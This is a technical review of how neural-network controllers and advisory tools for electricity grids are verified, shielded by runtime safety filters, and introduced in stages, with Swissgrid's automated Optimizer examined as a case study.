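Optimal power flow is the calculation of the cheapest generation that meets demand within the limits of the network. A neural network that approximates the answer may break those limits. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, calculated by how much, using the DC approximation on grids of 9 to 300 buses. Every load could vary independently between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum. The figures below are the largest line overload in MW:

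| Grid | Average over test cases | Worst of 100,000 samples | Calculated worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 1.0 | 37 | 120 |
| 57 buses | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 118 buses | 1.4 | 16 | 511 |
| 162 buses | 2.1 | 180 | 974 |
| 300 buses | 96 | 693 | 3,449 |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst violation was 33 times as large as the largest found in 100,000 samples and nearly 400 times the average. On the 57-bus grid, no demand in the region leads to an overload, which is the kind of result a safety case needs. A laptop took an average of only 3.4 minutes per grid to tighten the bounds on the units and 1.4 minutes to find the worst violations.

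The large overloads often occurred next to the one generator whose output the network did not predict. That generator makes up the difference between supply and demand, so it absorbs the errors in all the other predicted outputs. If 18 predicted outputs are each 10 MW too low, it has to produce an extra 180 MW, which the average error per generator hardly reveals.

These worst cases are slightly less certain than Venzke and colleagues claim. To save time, they fixed about 56 per cent of the units as permanently on or off because those units had never switched in the samples. A unit that stayed off in 100,000 samples could still switch on elsewhere in the region, which could make the true worst case larger. A strict proof can fix a unit only if the unit's bounds rule out switching.

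### Larger grids in 2025 and 2026

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) applied α,β-CROWN to the full AC equations on grids of 57 to 793 buses. Larger AC cases may have appeared since. The paper describes all the operational constraints as verified, meaning that the program proved an upper bound on each violation, but most of these bounds are well above zero.

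The table shows the 793-bus results for a neural network of 750 units that predicts the voltage at every bus. Giraud and colleagues trained one version normally and another with a penalty on its provable worst case. The figures are in per unit, where 1 is the nominal voltage for voltages and, on the usual base, 100 MW for power.

| Violation | Training | Worst of 5,000 test cases | Proven ceiling |
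|---|---|---|---|
| Generator power | Normal | 0.75 | 3,820 |
| Generator power | With penalty | 0.76 | 4.66 |
| Voltage | Normal | 0.01 | 53 |
| Voltage | With penalty | 0.05 | 0.35 |

A ceiling of 3,820 is 29 times the grid's total demand. Giraud and colleagues attribute such figures mainly to loose bounds and a 300-second time limit, so the true worst case is probably much lower, though nobody knows by how much. The penalty made the ceilings far more informative. Still, a voltage 0.35 beyond its limit would be disastrous on a real network, where the whole permitted range is usually 0.2 or less. On the 57-bus grid, the penalty eliminated line overloads.

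For DC power flow, *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) had already covered systems of up to 1,354 buses, but its guarantee limits how much more a learned answer could cost than the best one and does not address safety.

Line switching is harder to verify because each decision changes the grid. Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, trained networks to choose which lines to turn off when wildfire threatens, then searched for the demand levels at which those choices would cause the most lost load. On a 24-bus grid, the search found cases with 2.6 to 3.6 times as much lost load as the worst of 100 random samples. On a 118-bus grid, it found cases with 22 to 44 per cent more. The search took about half a minute at most, even for a network with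 nearly 10 million weights.

The paper's search may miss the worst case, so its result is a lower bound on the possible harm. The search can show that a tool is unacceptable, but it cannot prove that the switching is safe, despite the word "verification" in the paper's title.

### Stability proofs for closed loops

Even if each action of a closed-loop controller stays within a limit, the actions may gradually drive the system away from its normal state. One remedy is to prove that every state in a set leads to a state in the same set after one step, so that a system that starts in the set never leaves it. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* uses α,β-CROWN to find such sets for systems controlled by neural networks.

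Proving that the system also settles at the desired state requires a Lyapunov function, V. This quantity is zero at that state and positive everywhere else, and it always falls as the system moves, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Developers often train a second neural network to serve as V. Training checks these conditions only at sampled states, so a verifier then has to prove them over the whole region.

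The proof is hardest near the desired state, where V barely decreases and a solver cannot distinguish a small decrease from zero. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) excludes a small neighbourhood of that state. Under further conditions, its result shows that the system ends up near the desired state, but not that it settles exactly there. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) covers this neighbourhood with a separate linear analysis. *Hyperlyve* (2026) reports complete proofs for systems that other verifiers could not handle, but also shows that the general problem is co-NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case.

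All of this is general control research, and a comparable proof for a learned controller on a realistic grid is hard to find. The nearest equivalent, *Neural Decentralized Conditions for Power System Stability Analysis* (2026), trains neural networks to supply conditions for a stable grid, searches random operating points for counterexamples and retrains until it finds none. This tests the conditions thoroughly but does not prove that they hold at every operating point.

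### How far a proof reaches

A correct proof can still cover too narrow a range of operating conditions. The usual region of 60 to 100 per cent of maximum demand leaves out nights of low demand, when lightly loaded lines push voltage up. Widening the region makes the bounds looser and includes combinations that never occur, such as full demand in one street and 60 per cent in the next. An engineer therefore has to justify the region from demand records, and the tool must not give answers outside it.

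The equations may also be too simple. DC power flow leaves out voltages, so a proof based on it could not have covered the rising voltage in the Iberian blackout. Venzke and colleagues also assumed a fixed grid layout. The N-1 rule would require a further calculation for each of the 186 lines in their 118-bus grid, which would take about four hours in total at 1.4 minutes each. That is feasible, but a topology tool can choose among thousands of layouts. Line data may be wrong as well. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) addresses this by letting the electrical properties of lines vary within a range.

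A similar gap arises when a simplified model replaces the controlled system. One stability benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses a small neural network in place of a drone's equations of motion. A proof for that network applies to the drone only if someone also bounds how much the network's behavior differs from the drone's.

The list of properties to verify often has gaps that are easy to overlook. Giraud and colleagues bounded generator output, voltage and line flow, but did not bound how closely the predicted voltages match the actual demand at each bus. On the 793-bus grid, the match for active power at individual buses averaged 84.9 per cent with the penalty and 89.5 per cent without it. The predicted state could therefore satisfy every verified limit while representing a grid whose demand differs from the real one.

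The software can also undermine a proof. *TorchLean* (2026) notes that certificates often don't cover the program that runs, and that a bug can change the property being tested without causing a visible error. For example, the verifier might take demand in MW while the control-room version first divides it by 100. A proof also applies to only one set of weights, so the company has to repeat the verification whenever the network is retrained.

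### Training networks for proof

The strongest argument for designing a network so that its properties are easier to prove is that the drawbacks can be small. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis set 80 per cent of the weights to zero in a network for the 9-bus grid, which lowered accuracy by half a percentage point and made one proof more than 100 times faster. Giraud and colleagues' penalty lengthened training on the 793-bus grid by 42 per cent, from 20 to 28 hours, which hardly matters for a tool that may run for years. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, also reduced worst-case violations by building the physics of the grid into training.

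A simpler method is to train the network on a wider region than the tool will use. Venzke and colleagues trained networks on demands of 60 to 100 per cent and then verified them on 68 to 92 per cent. On the three grids they examined this way, every worst case fell to less than a fifth of its original size. However, the company may then use the tool only within the narrower range.

A network that is easier to verify can behave worse. On the 9-bus grid, the network with fewer weights slightly overestimated one safe region, while the original slightly underestimated it, which is the safer mistake. Giraud and colleagues' penalty cut the ceiling on voltage violations by a factor of 150 but raised the worst violation in the test cases from 0.01 to 0.05. A vendor who reports only the improved ceiling leaves out the larger violation found in testing.

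Some designers avoid part of the problem by adding a repair step that corrects the network's output. Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Optimization Learning*, calls the resulting models "trustworthy by design" because their answers always satisfy the constraints of the optimisation problem. Whether that makes them trustworthy depends on the constraints. In Chen and colleagues' DC problem, the repair step keeps generators within their limits, but the formulation penalises overloaded lines rather than forbidding them, so a "feasible" answer may still overload one.

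When an advisory tool has seconds to spare, checking each recommendation with a conventional power-flow calculation is usually easier than proving a property of every possible recommendation. Proof is more valuable for a controller that must act before such a calculation finishes.

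## Checking each action before it takes effect

An AC power-flow calculation can test a proposed switching action in milliseconds, and it works the same way whether the proposal came from a neural network, an optimiser or an engineer. A safety filter, also called a shield, is a separate check that blocks or corrects a proposed action that would break a limit. The safety claim then rests mainly on the filter rather than on the learned controller. This helps because engineers can usually specify the filter fully, inspect its code and test it by conventional methods.

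### What the check must guarantee

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes the check as a function φ(s, a) that equals 1 if it can verify that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The check may reject some safe actions, which costs money, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

An accepted action has to keep the network within its limits and leave at least one safe action available afterwards. Grid2Op, for instance, imposes waiting times between switching actions, so an action that lowers the flows at 5 p.m. may block the only remedy for an overload at 5.15 p.m. A check that covers only the next step would still accept the first action.

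If both conditions hold at every step, the network stays within its limits throughout the period the check covers. The proof is simple, but it assumes a model whose range of predicted outcomes always includes the real one. The model can otherwise be much simpler than the real network. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 studies that offered such hard guarantees, only six of them on power systems.

### Rejecting an action

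The simplest filter runs a power-flow study on the proposed action and rejects it if any line would exceed its limit. The controller then submits its next-ranked action, or the filter substitutes one known to be safe.

How much a simulation proves depends on what it includes. Krame Kadurha and colleagues simulate each candidate action with forecast demand, AC power flow and overload protection, but leave out random outages. An action can therefore pass even if the next outage would overload a line. By contrast, the agent in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) takes the ten actions its neural network ranks highest, simulates the loss of each line after each action, and picks the action with the lowest worst-case loading.

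That agent's contingency list omits one line, because losing it sets off a cascade within three steps whatever the agent does. The omission is reasonable for ranking actions, but the list would be misleading as a safety check, because a network that cannot survive the loss of that line does not meet the N-1 rule.

Designers can also remove unsafe actions from the controller's list beforehand, which is called masking. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) excludes every substation layout that would leave a generator or a customer load connected through a single line. Losing one line then cannot disconnect a generator or load, but it can still overload the remaining lines.

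Language-model tools also use rejection. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), a power-flow solver tests each command before the agent applies it to a simulated copy of the grid. The software then runs a second check for new violations and restores the earlier state if the plan has made things worse. Undoing a step is easy in a simulation, but on the real network a relay may already have tripped a line, so the agent has to finish all its checks before anyone switches any equipment.

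*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues that filtering a generative model's output is a brittle way to impose constraints. Even with an external checker, the paper argues, the model only makes proposals, and a separate set of rules has to govern what happens to them. This objection is strongest against prompt instructions, which a model can ignore. A filter that physically controls access to the breakers is enforceable, but the paper is right that rejecting an action doesn't by itself determine what to do next.

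### Moving it to the nearest permitted action

For generator outputs, which can take any value in a range, the filter can correct a proposal instead of rejecting it. It solves

minimise dist(a, â) over â, subject to φ(s, â) = 1

where a is the proposed action, â is the action the filter will carry out, and dist is a measure of how much they differ, often the sum of squared differences. Engineers call this projection.

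Suppose two generators must meet a demand of 100 MW, and the controller proposes 70 MW from the first and 30 MW from the second. The first generator's only line is rated at 60 MW. The filter minimises (â₁ − 70)² + (â₂ − 30)², subject to â₁ + â₂ = 100 and â₁ ≤ 60, which gives 60 MW from the first generator and 40 MW from the second.

The corrected action loads the line to exactly its limit. This is typical, because the permitted action nearest to an unsafe proposal lies on the boundary of the permitted set. Even a small error in the line's rating or the forecast can then cause an overload, so the filter should use a stricter limit, such as 57 MW.

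*Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (2022) applies projection to a learned controller for a small residential network. One constraint ensures that the network could run on its own if it lost its connection to the main grid. In simulations based on real measurements, the controller never broke a constraint. But the constraints did not include the power-flow equations or reactive power, so the result does not show that lines and voltages would have stayed within their limits.

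Projection is less suited to switching because a breaker is either open or closed. A filter can measure distance from the proposal by counting the switches that differ, but two layouts that differ by one switch may have very different flows. The nearest permitted layout may also lose all of the proposal's benefit, because topology actions often work only in combination.

### Switching to a simpler controller

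Some control loops are too fast for a full study of each action. Engineers can instead use the Simplex architecture, in which a simple backup takes over from the learned controller before the system reaches a state from which the backup could not recover. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the backup, the monitor and the switch between the controllers need verification, while the main controller does not. The main controller can be a neural network or even a human pilot.

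*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the backup can do much less than the controller it replaces. On a transmission grid, it might keep every line within its limit by making expensive changes to generation, without optimizing for cost.

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) built such a system for a simulated microgrid, a small network that can run separately from the main grid. A neural network controls a solar plant's voltage, which must stay within 3 per cent of its target. The backup is a droop controller, which adjusts voltage and frequency by a fixed proportional rule.

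The proof uses a function h of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state. As long as the droop controller is in charge, h cannot fall below zero once it is positive. The monitor predicts h one step ahead for the neural network's proposed action u, and switches to the droop controller if

ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0

where x is the current state, ĥ is the predicted value and λ is the largest possible error of that prediction. It also switches if the state comes close to the edge of the range for which the error bound is valid.

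In normal operation, the neural network brought the voltage to its target in 68 to 81 ms on average, compared with 102 to 116 ms for the droop controller. Damare and colleagues then searched 300,000 starting states for ones where a slight disturbance would cause the network to make an error, and found 19. In all 19, the network alone let the voltage leave its permitted range, and the backup prevented this.

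The monitor did not intervene too early either. When a deliberately bad controller kept raising the voltage, the monitor switched about three steps (9 ms) before the limit. However, the proof assumes exact equations and accurate measurements, and Damare and colleagues left the effects of noise and of uncertainty in the equations to later work.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. They added a rule for handing control back and retrained the neural network on its mistakes. In the microgrid tests, which use the same approach, the backup held control for 7 to 19 steps on average, less than a tenth of a second.

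A backup that has been proven safe in advance is much harder to find for a large transmission grid than for one solar plant. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace the advance proof. In one method, which Krasowski and colleagues describe for projection, the software accepts an action only if it has also found a sequence of further actions that leads to a safe resting state. If it finds no such sequence at the next step, it carries out the one it already has.

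### A shielded learning controller on simulated grids

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, trained controllers with PPO on Grid2Op's 14-substation grid to test a shield. In the hierarchical version, an upper layer proposes an action, and a lower layer simulates it one step ahead and blocks it if a line would exceed its limit. A line is overloaded when its loading is above 1. Each run lasts up to 200 steps, or about 17 hours of simulated time.

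| Grid | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, forced line outage | PPO alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | PPO with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Hierarchical with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid, no retraining | PPO alone | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Shield without hierarchy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchical without shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
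| | Hierarchical with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The shield tripled survival time in the outage test, which is good evidence that even a crude check helps. It did not make safety "a runtime invariant", as Malik claims, because the shielded PPO controller still reached an average peak loading of 1.14. The likely reason is that the forced outage itself overloads a line. Blocking an action and doing nothing, the response that Malik's appendix describes, leaves that overload in place. (The main text describes a different response, in which the shield looks for the nearest permitted action.)

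The evidence for the hierarchy is weaker. The outage test did not include a hierarchical controller without the shield, so it cannot separate the hierarchy's effect from the shield's. On the large grid, every version survived, including plain PPO, which had almost the same peak loading as the full system.

According to the appendix, the controllers could only disconnect a line or do nothing. A controller that had learned to do nothing most of the time would trigger few blocks and might survive well. Malik did not report a do-nothing baseline. With no failures in twenty runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. The preprint still contains an instruction to insert the charts, so its numbers should be treated as provisional.

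### Checking only some of the outages

A shield that enforces the N-1 rule has to simulate every credible outage after each proposed action. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) reports a measured time of about 12 ms per outage on a 300-bus grid, or about 3 seconds for all 268 credible outages. That is acceptable for one action, but checking 1,000 candidate actions would take nearly an hour, which is too long.

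Control rooms have long saved time by screening, in which a linear estimate picks out the dangerous outages and the software runs the full AC calculation only on those. But the estimate may be wrong, and nobody checks the outages it dismisses. Manoharan, an engineer at EPRI, adds a random check of those as well. Take a grid with 300 credible outages as an invented example:

1. The software gives each outage a score, which is the worst overload that the linear estimate predicts. This costs almost nothing.
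2. It draws 60 of the 300 outages at random, without regard to their scores, and runs a full AC power flow on each. This is the audit.
3. It considers skipping every outage that scores below some threshold. From the audited outages below that threshold, it calculates an upper confidence bound on the share of skipped outages that would overload a line.
4. It starts with a low threshold and raises it until the bound exceeds a set budget, such as 15 per cent, then keeps the last threshold that passed. It runs the full calculation on every outage above the threshold and skips the rest.

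If 200 of the 300 outages are below the final threshold and 40 of those were in the audit, the software skips the other 160 and runs 140 full studies.

The bound is calculated in the same way as the earlier one for fault tools. To rule out a rate above 15 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the software needs enough clean audited cases below the threshold, n, for 0.85ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. Since 0.85¹⁸ is 0.054 and 0.85¹⁹ is 0.046, 19 clean cases are enough. If one audited case is overloaded, the software needs 30 cases in total, including that one.

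Manoharan also lets the software try eight audit sizes and keep the cheapest. Each size gives it another chance of a lucky result, so he divides the error allowance by eight. The condition becomes 0.85ⁿ ≤ 0.00625, which requires 32 clean cases. (His own experiments used 90 per cent confidence, for which the two numbers are 15 and 27.)

Step 4 has a small flaw if followed literally. The lowest threshold may have only one outage below it, too few to supply 19 clean cases, so the search would stop immediately and the software would verify everything. The software therefore has to start from a threshold with enough audited outages below it, and choose that threshold without looking at the audit results.

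### Why thresholds from past data fail

The random audit matters because the software draws it from the grid's present state. A simpler design would set the threshold once, from historical studies, and keep using it. Manoharan tested the fixed threshold on three public grid models, with a budget of 15 per cent and demand rising beyond the historical range. It worked on the 300-bus grid, but on the 118-bus grid and PEGASE, a model with 1,354 buses, between 50 and 86 per cent of the skipped outages caused overloads.

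The threshold failed because scores that indicated safety in the historical data no longer did so on a stressed grid. On PEGASE, the linear estimate predicted no overload for 97 per cent of a set of outages that all caused one, so no threshold can separate those from harmless outages. Adding a 10 per cent safety margin to an ordinary screen did not help either, and about a third of the skipped outages still caused overloads.

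With the audit, the share of overloads among the unverified outages stayed far below the budget. The cost depended on how well the linear estimate worked on each grid:

| Grid | Outages that cause an overload | Overloads among unverified outages | Studies saved at 15% budget | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | 63% | 1.2% | 29% | 0 | 0 |
| 300 buses | 4% | 0.5% | 75% | 63% | 0 |
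| PEGASE | 34% | 0.3% | 53% | 47% | 24% |

The paper reports a saving of 29 to 75 per cent, but another of its tables implies 77 per cent for PEGASE.

A new controller can also change which states the grid enters. To test this, Manoharan compared conventional sharing of generation on the 300-bus grid with an optimiser that minimised cost and ignored the N-1 rule. With the optimiser, the share of outages that were dangerous rose from 30 to 61 per cent. A threshold set under conventional operation let through 16.6 per cent, slightly more than allowed. The audited method let through 4.3 per cent but had to run 84 per cent of the studies, so the saving fell to 16 per cent. The method therefore saves the most studies when the controller behaves much as operators did before.

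### What the budget permits

A 15 per cent budget is much weaker than the N-1 rule, under which the budget would be zero. In the example above, up to 30 of the 200 outages below the threshold could be dangerous. All 30 could be among the 160 that nobody checked, in which case 19 per cent of the unchecked outages would be dangerous. On the 300-bus grid, only 4 per cent of all outages caused overloads, so checking no outages at all would also have met the budget.

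Stricter budgets bring the method closer to the rule but soon remove the saving. With a budget of 1 per cent, the software has to verify everything on the two smaller grids. Manoharan states that the method does not replace a full check where policy requires one.

The guarantee also applies to only one decision at a time. A company that makes a decision every five minutes and wants 95 per cent confidence in a whole day of 288 decisions has to divide the error allowance by 288. It then needs 54 clean cases per decision instead of 19, or 67 if it also lets the software choose among eight audit sizes.

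The bound covers thermal limits but not voltage. It also leaves out outages that split the network, which make up about 5 per cent of outages on the 300-bus grid and may be among the most serious. Manoharan did not test a learned controller, although such controllers are the paper's motivation. The guarantee applies regardless of how the controller works, but the saving depends on the controller, and nobody has measured it for a trained one.

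The method seems best suited to narrowing a long list of candidate actions. The control room can then check the one action it chooses against all the outages, which takes 3 seconds on a grid of this size.

### Errors shared by controller and check

A filter with no coding errors can still accept an unsafe action if its network model is wrong. Suppose three identical lines, each rated 50 MW, connect two substations. One is out for repair, but the filter's model shows it in service. The other two carry a total of 90 MW. The filter calculates that losing one line would leave 45 MW on each of two remaining lines, so it accepts the action. Losing either working line would actually put all 90 MW on the other, 80 per cent above its rating. A random audit would not reveal the mistake, because the full AC calculation uses the same model.

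The danger is greater when the controller and the filter receive the same wrong data. Let p be the chance that the controller proposes an unsafe action, q the chance that the filter misses it when their errors are independent, and c the chance that shared data make an unsafe action look safe to both. The rate of unsafe actions is then about

c + (1 − c) × p × q

With p and q both at 1 in 100 and no shared errors, 1 action in 10,000 is unsafe. If c is 1 in 1,000, the rate rises to 11 in 10,000. Making the filter ten times better at catching independent errors would lower that rate by less than a tenth. The company would gain far more by giving the filter its own measurements, or at least its own confirmation of breaker positions.

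State estimation removes some bad readings, but the controller and filter usually both use its output, so an error it misses can affect both. A stricter limit in the filter covers small errors, such as a rating that is 3 per cent too high, but does not help if the model omits a line. A better safeguard is to compare the flows the filter predicted for each action with the flows measured afterwards. If they differ by more than a few per cent, the software should stop the controller until someone finds the cause. This check detects a wrong model only after an action, but often before an outage that would make the error dangerous.

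### Too little time or no safe action

A check that takes 3 seconds is too slow for a controller that acts every 3 milliseconds. Krasowski and colleagues note that in complex situations with little time, a ready-made backup action may be the only feasible option. Communication also adds delay. In the microgrid tests, the neural network ran on a computer outside the laboratory, and a round trip took 4.3 ms. The controller had to act every 3.2 ms, so each of its actions arrived one step late. The monitor avoided this delay by running inside the simulator, as a safety check should.

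The designer also has to decide what happens if a check does not finish. Rejecting the action is safe if it was meant to save money, but may be dangerous if it was meant to relieve an overload, because the line will trip if nobody intervenes. For likely outages, the software can calculate and check a remedy in advance and update it every few minutes.

Sometimes no permitted action exists. In the two-generator example, if demand rises to 130 MW and the second generator can produce at most 60 MW, the two generators can supply only 120 MW without exceeding the line's limit. The projection problem then has no solution. If the filter does nothing, the network remains unsafe, so the company has to specify a next step, such as disconnecting 10 MW of demand.

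If all ten candidate actions would lead to an overload after some outage, the agent in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* chooses the one with the lowest loading while every line is in service. This is a sensible way to choose the least bad action, but the network no longer meets the N-1 rule, so the control engineer needs an immediate alarm.

### When the filter blocks too much

A cautious filter may intervene so often that the learned controller hardly matters. If the controller runs for four hours on average before the backup takes over, and the backup then runs for two, the company benefits from machine learning only two-thirds of the time. Under the traditional rule, the backup stays in control once it takes over, so one false alarm ends that benefit until someone resets the system.

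Malik tested a shield with random proposals and with the trained controller on the 14-substation grid without outages. Average survival was 102 of 200 steps with random proposals and 188 with the trained controller, so training clearly helped there. A stronger comparison would use a few hand-written rules, which performed well in the Grid2Op competitions.

Developers can reduce interventions by penalising the controller in training each time the filter blocks it. This improved performance in Krasowski and colleagues' tests on a pendulum and a small drone. However, the controller learns what the filter accepts, including any unsafe actions the filter lets through. Final tests should therefore use a more detailed network model than the filter's, one that includes voltages and protection. In service, a sudden rise in blocked actions is a useful warning that the network has moved away from the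 conditions in the training data.

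## Moving a tool from trial to live operation

A tool that has passed its tests on recorded data and in simulation has not yet worked in a live control room, where readings arrive late, staff are busy and the network reacts to what the tool does. Companies therefore introduce such tools in stages, giving them a little more influence at each one. Swissgrid, Switzerland's transmission operator, has gone further than most, and since 2025 its Optimizer has activated balancing energy without human approval.

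### Five stages

The tool first runs on past data (replay), then on live data without its outputs affecting the network (shadow running). Next it advises operators, then it prepares actions that they approve one by one, and finally it acts on its own within limits. The table applies these stages to a tool that balances supply and demand every quarter of an hour. The numbers are examples. A company should set its own before each stage begins, because a team that has spent two years on a tool will be tempted to call a mediocre result good enough.

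| Stage | Evidence it yields | Criterion for moving on | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Forecast errors; proposals that would have broken a rule | Forecasts beat the present method on a year not used in training | The inputs contained data that nobody had at the time |
| Shadow running | Late or missing data, crashes, forecast errors on live data | A valid answer on time in 99.9% of quarter-hours, through the hardest season | Live errors much larger than in replay |
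| Advice | What operators do with the advice, and the results when they follow it | Operators consider most recommendations, and their reasons for rejecting some reveal no serious defect | Operators ignore the tool, or accept its advice unread |
| Action with approval | Whether commands reach the equipment correctly; results of the tool's own choices | 3,000 proposals in a row without a harmful one | An operator stops a harmful action of a kind nobody had foreseen |
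| Automatic action within limits | Results when nobody checks each action | Wider limits only after a clean record within the present ones | A drift alarm, a change in the network or a failed handover to staff |

If none of 3,000 proposals is harmful, the formula used earlier for fault tools rules out a harmful rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. Collecting that many proposals takes five months at 20 a day. In the last stage, the tool might be allowed to activate at most 100 MW at a time, and only on weekdays at first. Separate software should enforce these limits, as with any safety filter.

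Cremer, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks*, describe a similar path in nine levels of readiness, from a basic idea to routine use, and expect projects to move backwards along it. A tool at level 7 may return to level 4 if its performance drops because the live computers and data differ from those used in development. They also recommend testing first on clean synthetic data, where the right answer is known, and then on real data. If the tool does well on the synthetic data but badly on the real data, the data is the likely cause, and a new model may not help.

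### What shadow running cannot show

Suppose that at 10 a.m. a tool in shadow running predicts a shortage of 200 MW and would order 200 MW of reserve. The operator waits. At 10.15 a supplier notices the shortage and buys extra power, and the shortage shrinks to 50 MW. The company can score the forecast, which was 150 MW too high, but not the order, because the supplier might have bought nothing if the reserve had already been running.

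Shadow running therefore tests forecasts and data links well but decisions poorly. During shadow running, the tool's inputs also come from a network that people control. Once the tool takes over, its own actions affect the next set of readings, so a small repeated error, such as ordering slightly too much, can build up. Market participants may also adapt. For example, power stations may raise their prices for a product if they learn that the tool always orders it first.

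Operators do not see the tool's outputs during shadow running, so it also cannot test whether they will understand the advice or have time to read it.

The length of a trial matters less than the conditions it covers. ElCom's *Besondere Ereignisse in der Regelzone Schweiz im Jahr 2025* (2026), a report by the Swiss electricity regulator on the year's extreme events, found that half of the cost of balancing energy arose in about 7.5 per cent of the time, and a tenth in about 0.2 per cent, or some 70 quarter-hours. Extreme prices were most common in spring, on Sundays and around midday, when errors in solar forecasts are largest. A shadow run in August and September, the calmest months for imbalances, could have gone very well and still revealed little about how the tool would perform on a Sunday in March.

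### Swissgrid's Optimizer

Electricity suppliers and traders in Switzerland submit schedules in advance. When actual production or consumption differs from the schedules, Swissgrid makes up the difference with control energy, mostly from hydroelectric stations. Secondary control energy responds automatically but is expensive. Tertiary control energy is cheaper, but somebody has to order it ahead of time, so using it well depends on a good forecast of the imbalance. *Optimizer Autopilot*, Swissgrid's project description, describes how the tool monitors the balance, forecasts the need and orders energy in the cheapest market. It uses tertiary energy first, to keep secondary energy for critical situations.

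Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* describes how Swissgrid adopted a tool that recommended which energy to activate. The idea came from several Master's theses, and a team developed it into the tool. Control room staff were sceptical because they had done this work for decades, and they hardly used the tool, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help in the control room and increase use of the tool. At a joint meeting, the teams then decided to "simply give it a try", and they brought an automatic version into operation between January and May 2025. Operators still check the results regularly.

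Raising the usage rate was useful because the company can measure the result of each recommendation that somebody follows. But the rate is a poor criterion for moving a tool into live operation, because it measures how often people follow the advice, whether or not the advice is good. Interns who were there to increase the rate probably had little reason to reject a recommendation. The low usage also had a practical cause that automation removed. An operator who has to copy a recommendation into another system during a busy hour may skip it even if they trust it.

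Accounts differ slightly on how much the tool does on its own. Steiner writes that it activates energy "fully automatically", and Swissgrid's *ML & Optimization Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement, describes an autopilot that has been live since May 2025. Swissgrid's *Annual Report 2025* describes a tool that makes recommendations, but this may refer to the earlier part of the year.

The advertisement mentions machine-learning models and optimisation problems, so the tool probably combines a learned forecast with a conventional optimiser. Replay and shadow running can test the forecast thoroughly. The optimiser needs a different check, of whether its objective includes every cost that matters.

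Swissgrid does not appear to have published the limits on the Optimizer's actions, the conditions for a return to manual control, or any results from a trial stage. The market sets some limits, since the tool can activate only energy that providers have offered. Secondary control is also a conventional backstop that automatically corrects any imbalance the tertiary orders leave or create. A wrong forecast will therefore usually cost money well before it endangers the network, which makes a quick launch easier to defend. But secondary control has limited capacity. When the Bieudron power station failed on 12 February 2025, Switzerland suddenly needed more than 400 MW of secondary energy, which would have been harder to find if a forecasting error had already used part of the reserve.

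### What the Optimizer saved

The annual report credits the Optimizer with savings of "tens of millions of francs". Swissinfo puts them at €20 million. Swissgrid (2026) also reported that procurement costs fell from CHF 684.5 million to CHF 462.6 million in 2025, which it attributed mainly to better procurement and the Optimizer. Control energy, the part that the Optimizer handles, accounts for only CHF 63.3 million of that fall.

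Public figures allow a rough check. ElCom's *Potenza di regolazione ed energia di regolazione 2025* (2026), the summary of another of the regulator's reports, gives the volumes and costs:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary energy | 339 GWh, CHF 111.9m | 259 GWh, CHF 67.4m |
| Tertiary energy | 772 GWh, CHF 128.8m | 902 GWh, CHF 109.9m |
| Total | 1,111 GWh, CHF 240.6m | 1,161 GWh, CHF 177.3m |

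At 2024's average prices, the 2025 volumes would have cost about CHF 236 million. Lower prices therefore account for nearly CHF 59 million of the CHF 63 million fall in costs. A price cap on secondary energy took effect in March 2025, and ElCom found that it lowered the most expensive offers.

The shift from secondary to tertiary energy is consistent with what the Optimizer would be expected to do. If the 2025 total had been split as in 2024, Switzerland would have used about 95 GWh more secondary energy and 95 GWh less tertiary. Secondary energy cost on average CHF 138 more per MWh than tertiary in 2025 and CHF 163 more in 2024, so the shift was worth roughly CHF 13 to 16 million. The true value may be higher, because a good forecast avoids the most expensive secondary energy first.

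A saving of about €20 million is therefore plausible if the Optimizer caused nearly all of the shift. That is a large assumption, because the use of tertiary energy was already rising before 2025 and suppliers' solar forecasts improved during the year. Swissgrid (2026) itself credited the tool with only part of a 22 per cent drop in secondary activations over the first ten months.

### Three expensive days

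ElCom's report on extreme events seems to contain the only independent comments on the Optimizer. They are questions and suggestions about three days in 2025 rather than findings.

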